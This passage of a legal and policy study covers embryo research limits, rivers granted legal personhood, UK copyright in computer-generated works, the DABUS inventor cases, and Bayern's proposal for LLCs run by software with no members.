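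The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, took embryo growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work in 2021. It proposed no new limit and, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes, called for public discussion first. The Dutch Health Council recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA has also recommended a longer limit. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) proposed a maximum of 30 days. Under its plan, researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a licence condition.

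British law still makes it a crime to keep a human embryo in a laboratory after 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is earlier.

### Embryo models

Scientists can now also use stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, to make structures that resemble embryos without an egg, sperm or womb. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model that had grown for about eight days but looked much like a 14-day human embryo and released enough hormone to turn a pregnancy test positive. The number of days since scientists began growing such a model is therefore a poor guide to how far it has developed.

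Whether an embryo model legally counts as an embryo depends on the country. *Re-defining the human embryo* describes two kinds of legal definition. The older kind depends on fertilisation, though Australia and Germany have widened theirs to include other ways of creating an embryo. The other kind, used in Belgium and the Netherlands, disregards how the entity was made and considers only what it could become. Australia's regulator has decided that one kind of model, the iBlastoid, counts as an embryo, so researchers there need a licence to make it.

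Nobody can ethically carry out a test of potential, because that would mean putting a model in a woman's womb, though the test is attractive in principle. In 2023 a Chinese team tried the nearest substitute, putting monkey models into monkeys. A few of the animals showed early signs of pregnancy, but these soon ended. This suggests the models cannot yet develop very far, but it is weak evidence about better ones.

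British researchers and regulators have generally treated embryo models as outside the Act. A voluntary code published in 2024 requires a committee to review such work and prohibits putting a model into a womb, but sets no general limit on how many days a model may be grown. In a June 2026 briefing, *Key Messages*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked for targeted amendments to the Act and warned that legal action could otherwise halt the field. In 2001, Crane found that something most people called an embryo was outside the Act. A court might now do the reverse and decide that a sufficiently realistic model is inside it, and that scientists have been growing embryos without a licence.

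The society changed its international guidelines again in 2025. It dropped a four-year-old distinction between models of a whole embryo, which alone had required the strictest review, and models of part of one. All three-dimensional models now need oversight and a defined end point, and scientists must not transfer them to a womb or grow them until they might be viable.

### An American board with no members

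The United States considered a 14-day limit before Britain did. From 1975, federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it. In 1979 the board found such research acceptable in principle and suggested stopping at 14 days. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that the limit never became law, though American scientists still use it as a guide.

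The government let the board lapse in 1980 but still required its approval for federal funding. Researchers therefore could not get that funding until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. An expert panel then recommended funding some embryo research.

Congress instead restricted funding. Since January 1996 it has attached a condition, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to the health department's annual budget. The amendment forbids spending on creating human embryos for research or on research that destroys them. Its definition of an embryo was better drafted than the British one because it covered organisms derived by "fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means", a year before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced.

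Even so, a new technique soon raised a question about the wording. In 1998 a privately funded team obtained stem cells from human embryos. This destroyed the embryos, but other laboratories could grow the cells indefinitely. The health department's lawyers concluded that the government could fund work on the cells if it did not pay for obtaining them. A federal judge disagreed and halted the funding in 2010. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2011, by two votes to one, because it found ambiguity in the phrase "research in which" an embryo is destroyed.

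The amendment applies only to federal money. Advanced Cell Technology used private funds, so its work in Massachusetts, which Lord Hunt cited to justify an emergency law in Britain, broke no federal law. Some states have their own bans, but the US has no equivalent of the HFEA.

The amendment also works rather like a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress has renewed the amendment every year for three decades. An expiry date does not make legislators reconsider a rule if renewing it is easiest.

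### Frozen embryos in Alabama

The United States has no national statute, so state courts have had to decide what an embryo is when people sue over one. In 1992 the Tennessee Supreme Court settled a divorcing couple's dispute over seven frozen embryos. It held that the embryos were neither persons nor property but belonged to an interim category deserving "special respect", much as the Warnock committee had said.

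On 16 February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court took a very different view in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine*. In 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile had wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room and picked up several frozen embryos. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped the embryos on the floor, destroying them. Three couples sued under an 1872 statute that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a child.

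Alabama's courts had already held that the statute covered a fetus in the womb at any stage. The clinic did not dispute that life begins at fertilisation, but asked for an exception for embryos outside the body. Justice Jay Mitchell, writing the main opinion, found no such exception in the text. He reasoned that if location mattered, a baby that had developed in an artificial womb would have no protection either. Justice Greg Cook, dissenting, replied that nobody in 1872 would have understood the law to cover even an unborn child, let alone a frozen embryo. He added that the decision would almost certainly end IVF in the state.

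Several clinics, including the one at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, stopped treatment within days. Clinics routinely freeze, thaw and discard embryos, and any of these steps might now lead to a wrongful-death claim. On 6 March, nineteen days after the ruling (the same interval as for Britain's emergency Act), the governor signed a law giving immunity to anyone who provides or receives IVF services if an embryo is damaged or dies.

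The immunity law did not reverse the ruling or define what an embryo is. A frozen embryo in Alabama is still a child under the wrongful-death statute, but nobody who provides or receives IVF is liable if it dies during the treatment, so its legal status has little practical effect.

British and Alabama judges each extended an old statute to something its drafters had not foreseen. The British ruling put cloned embryos under a regulator that could write detailed conditions, while the Alabama ruling exposed clinics to lawsuits with no regulator to turn to. Whether there was a regulator explains more of the difference in results than the judges' methods of interpretation do.

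### Arguments over a clear but arbitrary line

The 14-day rule did not settle the moral dispute. People who thought it wrong to destroy embryos in 1984 still thought so afterwards, and the Pro-Life Alliance was arguing for them in 2001. The Warnock committee, which did not expect to convert them, wanted a rule that people with different beliefs could live under, and by that standard the rule has done well. A House of Commons committee concluded, in Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005), that treating the embryo's status as growing gradually was hard to write into law but still the soundest approach.

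Nobody could have broken the rule in its first 26 years, so its long survival is less impressive than it looks. The decade since 2016 is a much better test, because scientists have had a strong reason to cross the line. They have lobbied to move it while still obeying it.

They have had more trouble explaining why a new line should hold. 许 (2026) reports in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese news article on the Nuffield review, that the review's working group chose 30 days rather than 28 to improve the chance of observing the last stage of neural tube closure. That reason concerns what scientists want to see. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist, gave a reason based on the embryo itself, saying that at 30 days it is still far from being able to feel pain. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who criticised the usual story of Asilomar, replied that useful results do not justify abolishing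 an ethical boundary. He said that doctors may not destroy groups of neurons in a living volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer consents and the experiment would certainly teach them something.

The working group also considered a 56-day limit. Most major organs have formed by then, and scientists could study how alcohol or infection affects them. The group consulted 110 members of the public, who were less willing to accept this limit.

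## Rivers as legal persons: a negotiated statute, a suspended judgment and a political reaction

The law already had rules about who could fish in rivers, build on their banks or draw water from them when, mostly after 2010, some legislatures, judges and voters gave rivers rights of their own. No new technique had forced them to decide what a river is, and they acted before anyone had agreed what it would mean for a river to hold a right or owe money.

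### Guardians for trees and idols

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans and rivers. He wrote quickly because a suitable case was on its way to the US Supreme Court. The Forest Service had given Disney permission to build a ski resort in a Californian valley. A lower court had ruled, as Community Rights US recounts, that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could not sue because the resort would not harm the club itself, so Stone proposed letting the valley sue.

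Courts appoint guardians for infants, who cannot instruct a lawyer any more than a valley can. Stone pointed out that giving rights to children, women and companies had once seemed unthinkable too. He did not want to ban cutting down trees, and he did not think nature needed the same rights as human beings.

He set three conditions for a thing to hold rights in its own name. Somebody must be able to sue on its behalf, the court must count the damage to the thing itself, and any remedy must benefit it. If a paper mill pollutes a stream, ordinarily only a landowner downstream can sue, the court considers only the landowner's losses, and the landowner keeps the damages. If the stream had rights, a guardian could sue even if no landowner cared, and the money would go towards cleaning up the water.

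The Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club by four votes to three. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent, according to USC Gould School of Law, and argued that if ships and corporations could be parties to a lawsuit, so could a valley. He used corporations as a precedent even though he had spent years denying that they were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment.

Indian courts had accepted a similar arrangement for about a century. In Indian law, a consecrated Hindu idol is a juristic person that can own land and money. In 1875 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, explained that property belongs to an idol "only in an ideal sense". A human manager, called a shebait, has to look after the property, with at least the powers of someone managing an infant's inheritance. In 1969 India's Supreme Court held that the government could tax an idol through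 its shebait. The doctrine separates a temple's property from the manager's own without requiring a judge to decide whether a god is present in the idol.

### The Whanganui settlement

The Whanganui River runs about 290 kilometres through New Zealand's North Island. The Māori tribes, or iwi, who live along it began petitioning Parliament in the nineteenth century. Between 1938 and 1962 they also claimed the riverbed in court, and lost. According to the explanatory note to the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, their main grievances were that the Crown had taken control of the river, removed minerals and traditional structures from it, and diverted its headwaters to generate electricity.

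The Crown and the iwi signed a settlement in August 2014. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which carried it out, received royal assent on 20 March 2017. The Act describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with physical and metaphysical elements. It calls this whole Te Awa Tupua and declares it a legal person.

Making the river a legal person avoided the argument over ownership. Governments had not wanted to hand the river to the iwi. The iwi, who have a saying that "I am the River and the River is me", did not regard it as something anyone could own. Under the Act, the parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned now belong to the river.

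Two guardians act for the river. The iwi and the government each nominate one, and they appoint both jointly. The guardians have three advisers. A separate group of up to seventeen people writes a strategy for the river's health, with seats for the iwi, local councils, farmers, tourism and Genesis Energy, the company that diverts the headwaters. The government paid the iwi NZ$80 million in redress and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river, which the guardians distribute to applicants.

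Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain statutes must "recognise and provide for" its status and values, or at least "have particular regard to" them, and explain in writing how they did so. But they keep their discretion and must still follow the purpose of the statute they are applying.

The river does not own its water or its fish. Private property rights, public access and existing permits, including those for the hydroelectric scheme, continue. Taking, damming or diverting the water, or discharging waste into it, does not require the guardians' consent, though using the bed may. The guardians cannot sell or mortgage the bed the Crown handed over. On the bundle view, the river has several of a company's incidents (it can own land, hold money and sue) but only weak protection for its own body.

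The drafters also considered liability. The guardians are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. The Act excludes some of the liabilities the river would otherwise have as a landowner, and leaves certain liabilities with the Crown.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that a river cannot itself be a legal person, because a legislature can create or abolish a legal person but not a river. In their view, the person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. Their argument shows that the river and its legal status are different things, but not that the status belongs to an organisation. The law can take a status away from its holder without ending the holder's existence, as slave codes did when they took most of the incidents of personhood away from human beings.

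Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that the Act does not claim the river is conscious. The river has its status because local Māori regard it as an ancestor, to whom they owe care in return for what it has given them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a family or small community might one day feel the same about an AI system that had advised it for generations.

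### The Ganges and the Yamuna

On the day the Whanganui Act received assent, two judges in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons.

The case began with a petition by Mohammad Salim about illegal building and mining beside the Ganges. In December 2016 Uttarakhand's High Court ordered officials to evict two occupiers from government land, banned mining in the riverbed, and told the central government to set up a management board for the Ganges. The occupiers were still there in March. Neither Uttarakhand nor neighbouring Uttar Pradesh had cooperated over the board, and the judges called this "a sign of non-governance".

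The judges then went much further, in a judgment that Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017) reproduces. They wrote that the rivers were losing "their very existence", which called for extraordinary measures. They quoted at length from the idol cases, cited textbook definitions of a person, including Salmond's, and reasoned that the law can recognise any entity as a person to serve society's needs and faith. They gave both rivers, with every tributary and stream, the rights, duties and liabilities "of a living person". Three officials would act in place of parents: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary, and its senior lawyer, the advocate general. Ten days later, as Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature* reports, the same court extended personhood to glaciers, lakes, forests, meadows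 and the air.

The idol cases were a good precedent for appointing guardians but a poor one for liability. A shebait looks after a known estate, and idols seldom injure anyone, whereas the Ganges floods. Flash floods in Uttarakhand killed thousands of people in 2013, and LSE (2017) reports that dams on the upper river received most of the blame. The state therefore asked the Supreme Court who would pay if flood victims sued. The obvious defendants were the guardians, two of whom were the state's most senior officials. Victims would have been far from certain to win, since they would still have had to show that somebody had done something wrong, but the judgment did not address who would be liable.

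The state also objected, according to Bar and Bench, that both rivers flow through other states, where Uttarakhand's court has no authority. It argued that the central government should make policy for the rivers, according to SCC Online. This was a strong point, although an awkward one for a state government that had not been cooperating with the central government.

On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court of India suspended the judgment in a single sentence: "In the meantime, the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed." The court gave no reasons and did not decide whether the rivers were living entities. Krishna (2017), in *Aren’t Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, complained that the press had reported the stay as a ruling that they were not. The court's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2017) shows that the appeal was still pending that November, and no final ruling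 seems to have followed.

| | Whanganui | Ganges and Yamuna |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the status | A settlement, then a statute | A judgment in a case about illegal building and mining |
| Guardians | One from the iwi, one from the government | Three government officials |
| Money | A fund of NZ$30 million | None |
| Existing uses | The Act preserves them | The judgment left them unclear |
| Liability | The Act allocates it | "Liabilities of a living person", with no details |
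| Territory | One catchment in one country | Several states, and Bangladesh downstream |
| Outcome | Still in force | Suspended after 109 days |

Some Indian judges still favour legal personhood for rivers. Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu’s Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a legal person* reports that the Supreme Court refused in 2023 to extend personhood to non-human and non-living things, but that the Madras High Court recognised the Tamirabharani as a person in July 2026. The river runs entirely within Tamil Nadu, so the objection about other states' waters does not apply.

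### Lake Erie and the Mar Menor

In 2014, toxic algae in Lake Erie left around half a million people in and near Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. In February 2019, the city's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue to enforce it. A farming partnership challenged it in court the next day. A federal judge struck it down a year later because it was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. He also held that the city had exceeded its powers, and noted that four states and two countries border the lake. By then the Ohio legislature had passed a law denying nature and ecosystems standing to sue.

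Spain's Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia, has kept its legal personhood. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algal blooms, and large numbers of dead fish washed up in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a proposal to make the lagoon a legal person, and the national parliament did so in September 2022. The law set up three bodies to represent, monitor and advise on the lagoon, and lets anybody go to court on its behalf. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024. Toledo's voters wanted much the same thing, but they tried to regulate an international lake through a city charter.

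### Whether the rivers are better off

There is little evidence that personhood has made any river cleaner. Policy Circle's *Legal personhood to sacred rivers* finds no substantial improvement in the Ganges or the Yamuna, where untreated sewage and industrial waste are still serious problems. Eight years after the judgment, Tatsat Chronicle reported that no Indian government had put the idea into practice or even examined it. The Indian rivers are a poor test of personhood, though, because the judgment was in force for less than four months.

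The Whanganui is a better test, and the clearest changes there are in how the river is managed. The iwi now have a formal role in decisions about it, and the partners rebuilding the port at its mouth have adopted the river's statutory values as their guide. Ellis (2025) reported in *Groundbreaking law Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* that the Act won an international award in 2025, but the award does not show whether water quality has improved. Genesis still diverts the headwaters, as the Act allows.

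No study seems to have compared the Whanganui's water, before and after 2017, with that of similar rivers. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because the settlement brought money, new institutions and an official apology as well as personhood. A well-funded river authority with half its seats reserved for the iwi might have achieved as much without personhood.

Rights for nature have had more effect in Ecuador, whose 2008 constitution grants them directly. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. The judges had a constitutional text to enforce, and nobody had to make the forest a legal person first. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights in 2016, but illegal gold mining has continued along it.

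### Everett's vote and House Bill 2029

Everett is a city of about 110,000 people north of Seattle, on the Snohomish River. In November 2024 its voters approved, by 56.7 to 43.3 per cent, rights for the part of the river's watershed inside the city, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish River Didn’t Hold Up* (2025). The watershed gained a right to "exist, regenerate and flourish", which residents, organisations and city agencies could enforce, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *City in Washington Votes to Grant Local River Legally Enforceable Right*.

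The measure came close to meeting Stone's three conditions. According to the Snohomish County Auditor's *Local Voters' Pamphlet* (2024), any damages would go to the city, which could spend them only on restoring the watershed, and a person who sued would not have to prove the cause of the damage to a scientific certainty. Builders objected in particular to the rule on proof because they expected it to encourage frivolous lawsuits.

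Builders' associations and local developers challenged the measure in court in January 2025. The city also argued against it, according to KUOW's *Can a watershed have legal rights?*. That November, Judge Jennifer Langbehn ruled that it went beyond what a local initiative can do. BIAW's *Court strikes down Everett initiative giving legal rights to Snohomish River watershed*, an account by one of the plaintiffs, quotes her as finding it "directly contrary to the water rights system established by the State". The Herald's *Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters* (2025) reports that she followed an earlier Washington Supreme Court decision against a similar proposal in Spokane. Standing for Nature, the non-profit that wrote the initiative, said it would appeal and complained that the court had not engaged with the main legal issues. The complaint is understandable,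 because Langbehn ruled on the limits of local initiatives without deciding whether a river can have rights.

State legislators had responded well before the ruling. On 27 February 2025, less than four months after the vote, Representatives Abell and Corry introduced the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025). The Regulatory Review quotes Abell as calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill would stop courts, state agencies and the legislature itself from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories of thing. Artificial intelligence is first on the list and bodies of water are third. The others include land, plants, animals, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather.

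The Everett vote was not about AI. Abell and Corry took the list and its definitions from a Utah statute that was in force before the vote. Their bill defines land as "the solid terrestrial surface or subsurface of the earth" but does not define artificial intelligence. The House sent the bill to a committee the day they introduced it, and BillTrack50's *HB2029* (2025) records no progress since.

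## Works and inventions made by machines: a 1988 copyright rule and the search for an AI inventor

In 1988, decades before House Bill 2029, the British Parliament wanted somebody to own the copyright in texts and pictures that a computer had produced without a human author. It specified who the owner would be without deciding what artificial intelligence was or whether it could be a legal person. Thirty years later, an American computer scientist tried nearly the opposite, asking patent and copyright offices to name his machines as inventor and author.

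### An owner for works with no author

Copyright normally belongs first to a work's author, or to the author's employer. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years, whereas copyright in a human author's work now lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Parliament used nearly the same phrase for films, where it usually meant the producer, who hired the crew and paid the bills.

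Parliament acted without the pressure of a scandal or a lost lawsuit. The 1956 Act then in force required a work to have an author, and Hart (1988), in *Copyright and computer generated works*, saw some doubt about whether a computer's output had copyright at all. In a 1985 case about grids of letters that a computer produced for a newspaper competition, an English judge had compared the computer to a pen and held that the programmer was the author.

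The government at first saw no need for a special rule. According to Goold's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (2021), the government's 1986 white paper found that the lack of one caused no practical problems, and added that if nobody had used any skill or effort, there was nothing worth protecting. Lobbyists disagreed. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), a study of the archives, finds that they feared the 1956 Act would not protect a computer's output unless a human directly controlled how it was made. They asked for a separate, more limited right like the one for sound recordings, but got a clause in the rules on authorship instead.

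Lord Young, the trade secretary, introduced the bill in November 1987. In Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill* (1987) he says, without giving an example, that it "may already be feasible" for a computer to generate works with no human author, and he calls the bill the first copyright law anywhere to address artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what ministers had in mind besides AI: statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists). Computers could also draw, and the artist Harold Cohen had exhibited drawings by his program AARON at the Tate Gallery in 1983. But he had spent years writing its rules for composing a picture, so even there a human author was easy to identify.

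Ministers did not give the new owner moral rights, which let an author insist on being named and object to damaging changes. In a later debate, recorded in Hansard as *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill*, Lord Beaverbrook explained that the person making the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". This was a sensible reason to withhold moral rights, but it made copyright in the work harder to justify.

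### A pool game and some pie charts

A court first applied section 9(3) in 2006, in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*. Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money and accused two rivals of copying it. The player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to shoot, and the program assembled each frame from images that Nova's designer had drawn. The sequence of frames depended largely on how the player played, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. Mr Justice Kitchin nevertheless held that if the frames were computer-generated, the designer had made the arrangements for them. The player had contributed no artistic skill or labour: "All he has done is to play the game." Nova still lost, because its rivals had not copied enough.

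The section came up again in *THJ Systems v Sheridan*, a case about software that drew charts for financial traders. The developer and a user both claimed to own the charts under section 9(3), and the trial judge's list of issues included who the author of the charts was. Inner Temple Library's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024) remarks that one might therefore have expected the courts to interpret the section. The Court of Appeal instead decided in 2023 that the developer had made enough creative choices in designing the charts to have ordinary copyright in them.

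*THJ* also made section 9(3) harder to use. Literary and artistic works have copyright only if they are original, which British judges in 1988 took to require sufficient skill, labour and judgment. In 2009 the European Court of Justice held that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and later cases referred to free choices and a personal touch. In *THJ*, the Court of Appeal confirmed that this is the British test too. Wolters Kluwer's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* describes it as more demanding than the old one.

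Goold argues that this leaves section 9(3) with no practical effect. If somebody made the creative choices, that person is an ordinary author and doesn't need the section. If nobody did, the work is not original and there is no copyright to own. He thinks the contradiction existed from the start, since a machine could not show skill or judgment in the required sense either. Lord Beaverbrook's speech supports him, because ministers expected works made without anyone's creative effort but still required them to be original.

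The UK government accepts that there seems to be a contradiction. It doubts that a court would hold that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. This prediction is reasonable, given how far the law lords went to bring cloned embryos under the 1990 Act. But what test of originality a court would use instead is unclear.

### One picture of a heron

Suppose a shopkeeper in Leeds types "a heron in a raincoat waiting for a bus, railway poster style" into a commercial image generator. She prints the first result on mugs, and a rival shop copies the picture.

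She is probably not an ordinary author, because she chose the subject and style but the model determined the bird's pose, the colours and the composition. If she had redrawn the heron or built a larger design around it, she would have ordinary copyright in what she added. Because she did neither, she has to rely on section 9(3) to claim copyright.

The government's report says that with a general-purpose system the author will "usually" be the person who entered the prompt. Without the shopkeeper there would be no picture of the heron, but without the player in *Nova* there would have been no frames, and that was not enough to make the player their author. The shopkeeper can answer that a player only aims a cue at balls somebody else has drawn, while she decided what the picture would show.

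The developer's case rests on what it did before she typed. Its staff gathered the training data, designed the model and paid for the computing, which seems to count as making arrangements. In *Nova* the person who built the system won, but that person had drawn the table and the balls, whereas nobody at the AI company had thought of a heron in a raincoat. Developers also don't seem to want the right. OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in generated outputs, and a developer's terms of service may assign whatever rights it has to the user.

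The rival's best defence is that nobody owns the picture. Section 9(3) identifies the author of a work that qualifies for copyright, and a picture that reflects no human's creative choices may not qualify. The shopkeeper has a better claim than the developer, but a court could well accept this defence and let the rival keep selling mugs.

She might do better in China, where a court held in *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun* that a man owned an AI-generated image because he had determined some of its details through his prompts. The US Copyright Office considers that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control to be the author.

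### From no evidence of harm to no evidence of benefit

The British government reviewed section 9(3) in 2021 and 2022 and kept it, saying that there was no evidence it was harmful and that AI was still at an early stage. When it consulted again, from December 2024 to February 2025, it preferred to remove the section unless respondents gave enough evidence of its benefits.

Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered the questions about computer-generated works. Of those who answered them in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection. Many feared that a flood of machine-made work would compete with their own. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since many respondents worked in the creative industries and used template answers. It is more telling that few AI companies discussed the section in any detail, and that some said they would not be affected.

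In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the section, but to monitor its use in case evidence of its value emerged. Works that people make with AI's help would keep ordinary copyright. Music and video made entirely by machines could still be protected as recordings and films, which do not need to be original, so the change would mainly affect text and still images.

The government had little more evidence in 2026 than in 2022, but the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to remove the rule to those who wanted to keep it.

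### DABUS goes to the patent office

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built a system of neural networks called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). In 2018 he began applying for patents on a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. He said he had invented neither and named DABUS as the inventor. He sought the patents for himself, as the machine's owner.

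Patent law had no equivalent of section 9(3), so officials and judges had to decide whether a machine could be an inventor.

| Decision-maker | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| South African patent office, July 2021 | Granted a patent | It checks the paperwork but does not examine the substance of applications |
| Federal Court of Australia, one judge, July 2021 | For Thaler | An "inventor" can be a thing that invents, as a dishwasher is a thing that washes dishes, and the statute did not exclude this |
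| European Patent Office, board of appeal, December 2021 | Against | An inventor must have legal capacity, and a machine has no rights to pass on |
| Federal Court of Australia, five judges, April 2022 | Against | The right to a patent begins with a human inventor |
| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, August 2022 | Against | The statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being |
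| UK Supreme Court, December 2023 | Against | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning a machine does not bring a right to its inventions |

Nobody in South Africa ruled that a machine can invent, so the patent there is much less significant than the headlines about the first AI inventor suggested.

Thaler also had to show how the right to a patent had passed from DABUS to him. The first Australian judge thought it was enough that Thaler owned and controlled the machine. In Britain, Thaler relied on an old rule under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Lord Kitchin, who had decided the *Nova* case seventeen years earlier, rejected this argument because the rule applies to physical things, and an invention is not one. He added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

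In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also held that only a human being can be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. This is close to what section 9(3) does for copyright.

The courts took Thaler's account as given and asked what followed in law, so none of these decisions establishes that DABUS invented anything. The rulings give applicants a reason to exaggerate a human's part in an invention, since an applicant who admits that no human conceived it gets no patent, and an examiner will find it hard to detect the exaggeration.

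### *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*

In 2018 Thaler also applied to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a system called the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) attributes the picture to DABUS, but the application did not. The US Copyright Office refused the application because the picture had no human author, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023.

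In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at how Congress had used the word. Several of the Act's provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright belongs first to the author, but a machine cannot own property. The length of copyright is measured by the author's life, and the author's surviving spouse or children can inherit certain rights.

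Thaler argued that an author need not be human, because a company can be the author of its employees' work. The judges replied that a human being still makes such work, and that under the Act the employer is only "considered" its author. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The court would not consider this argument, since he had told the Copyright Office that no human being had made the picture.

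Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether a work could have copyright without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The government's lawyers urged the justices not to take the case, though IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that people on both sides of the debate wanted an answer. On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeal ruling therefore stands, but Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that the justices have not addressed the issue themselves.

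Thaler disclaimed any part in making the picture, so his case did not settle what happens in the more common situation, where a person does take part. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register the image, and Allen sued it in 2024.

### Did it help to act early?

Supporters of section 9(3) value it for certainty. Goold cites the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, who has argued that other countries should adopt it. Ireland, New Zealand, India, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, though courts there have hardly tested them either. The government found minimal evidence that businesses rely on the section, and in *THJ*, where both sides did rely on it, each thought it favoured them. Both facts weaken the argument that cases are rare because the section makes ownership obvious.

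The objection to the 1988 rule is that Parliament wrote it for machines it had not seen. The word "arrangements" made sense when one firm typically wrote a program, ran it and kept the results. An AI-generated image today depends on a developer, a user and the many artists whose work trained the model, and the section does not say how to choose between them. The economic argument for the rule is also weaker now. Ministers wanted to encourage investment in output that was then expensive to produce, but a user can now generate a picture for almost nothing. Goold sees no sign that the market would supply too few pictures without the rule.

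*Submission* (2025), a response to the consultation, argues that the section should be amended to cover generative AI directly because such systems are more than tools but not fully creative. This would remove some of the doubt about the section's scope, but it would not show why the pictures need an owner.

The mistake has done little harm so far, because the right was narrow and few people used it. Parliament also avoided, in copyright, the kind of dispute that occupied patent courts for years. If it had written a similar rule for inventions, Thaler could probably have applied for his British patents as the person who made the arrangements, and no judge would have had to decide whether DABUS was an inventor.

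## Companies without people: from DAOs to AI-run companies

In the DABUS cases, several judges pointed out that a machine cannot own or transfer a patent. A company can, so someone who put software in charge of a company, and left no human able to overrule it, would give the software control of property, contracts and lawsuits without asking a court to treat a machine as a person. Some lawyers have argued since 2014 that American law may already allow this. In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed laws for AI-run companies, meaning legal entities in which an AI system makes the daily decisions, whether or not a human remains liable for them.

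### A company whose last member leaves

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, published the original argument in 2014. It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, have much the same protection from its debts as Salomon had. An LLC's operating agreement, the contract that governs how it works, can say almost anything. Bayern's method has four steps:

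1. Somebody forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She adds a clause under which the LLC continues even if it has no members.
4. She resigns.

The third step is needed because a model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern concluded that the founder can remove this rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that such an agreement cannot change. The LLC would then own its assets, nobody would own the LLC, and the program would decide what the LLC did. He also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs are each other's only member.

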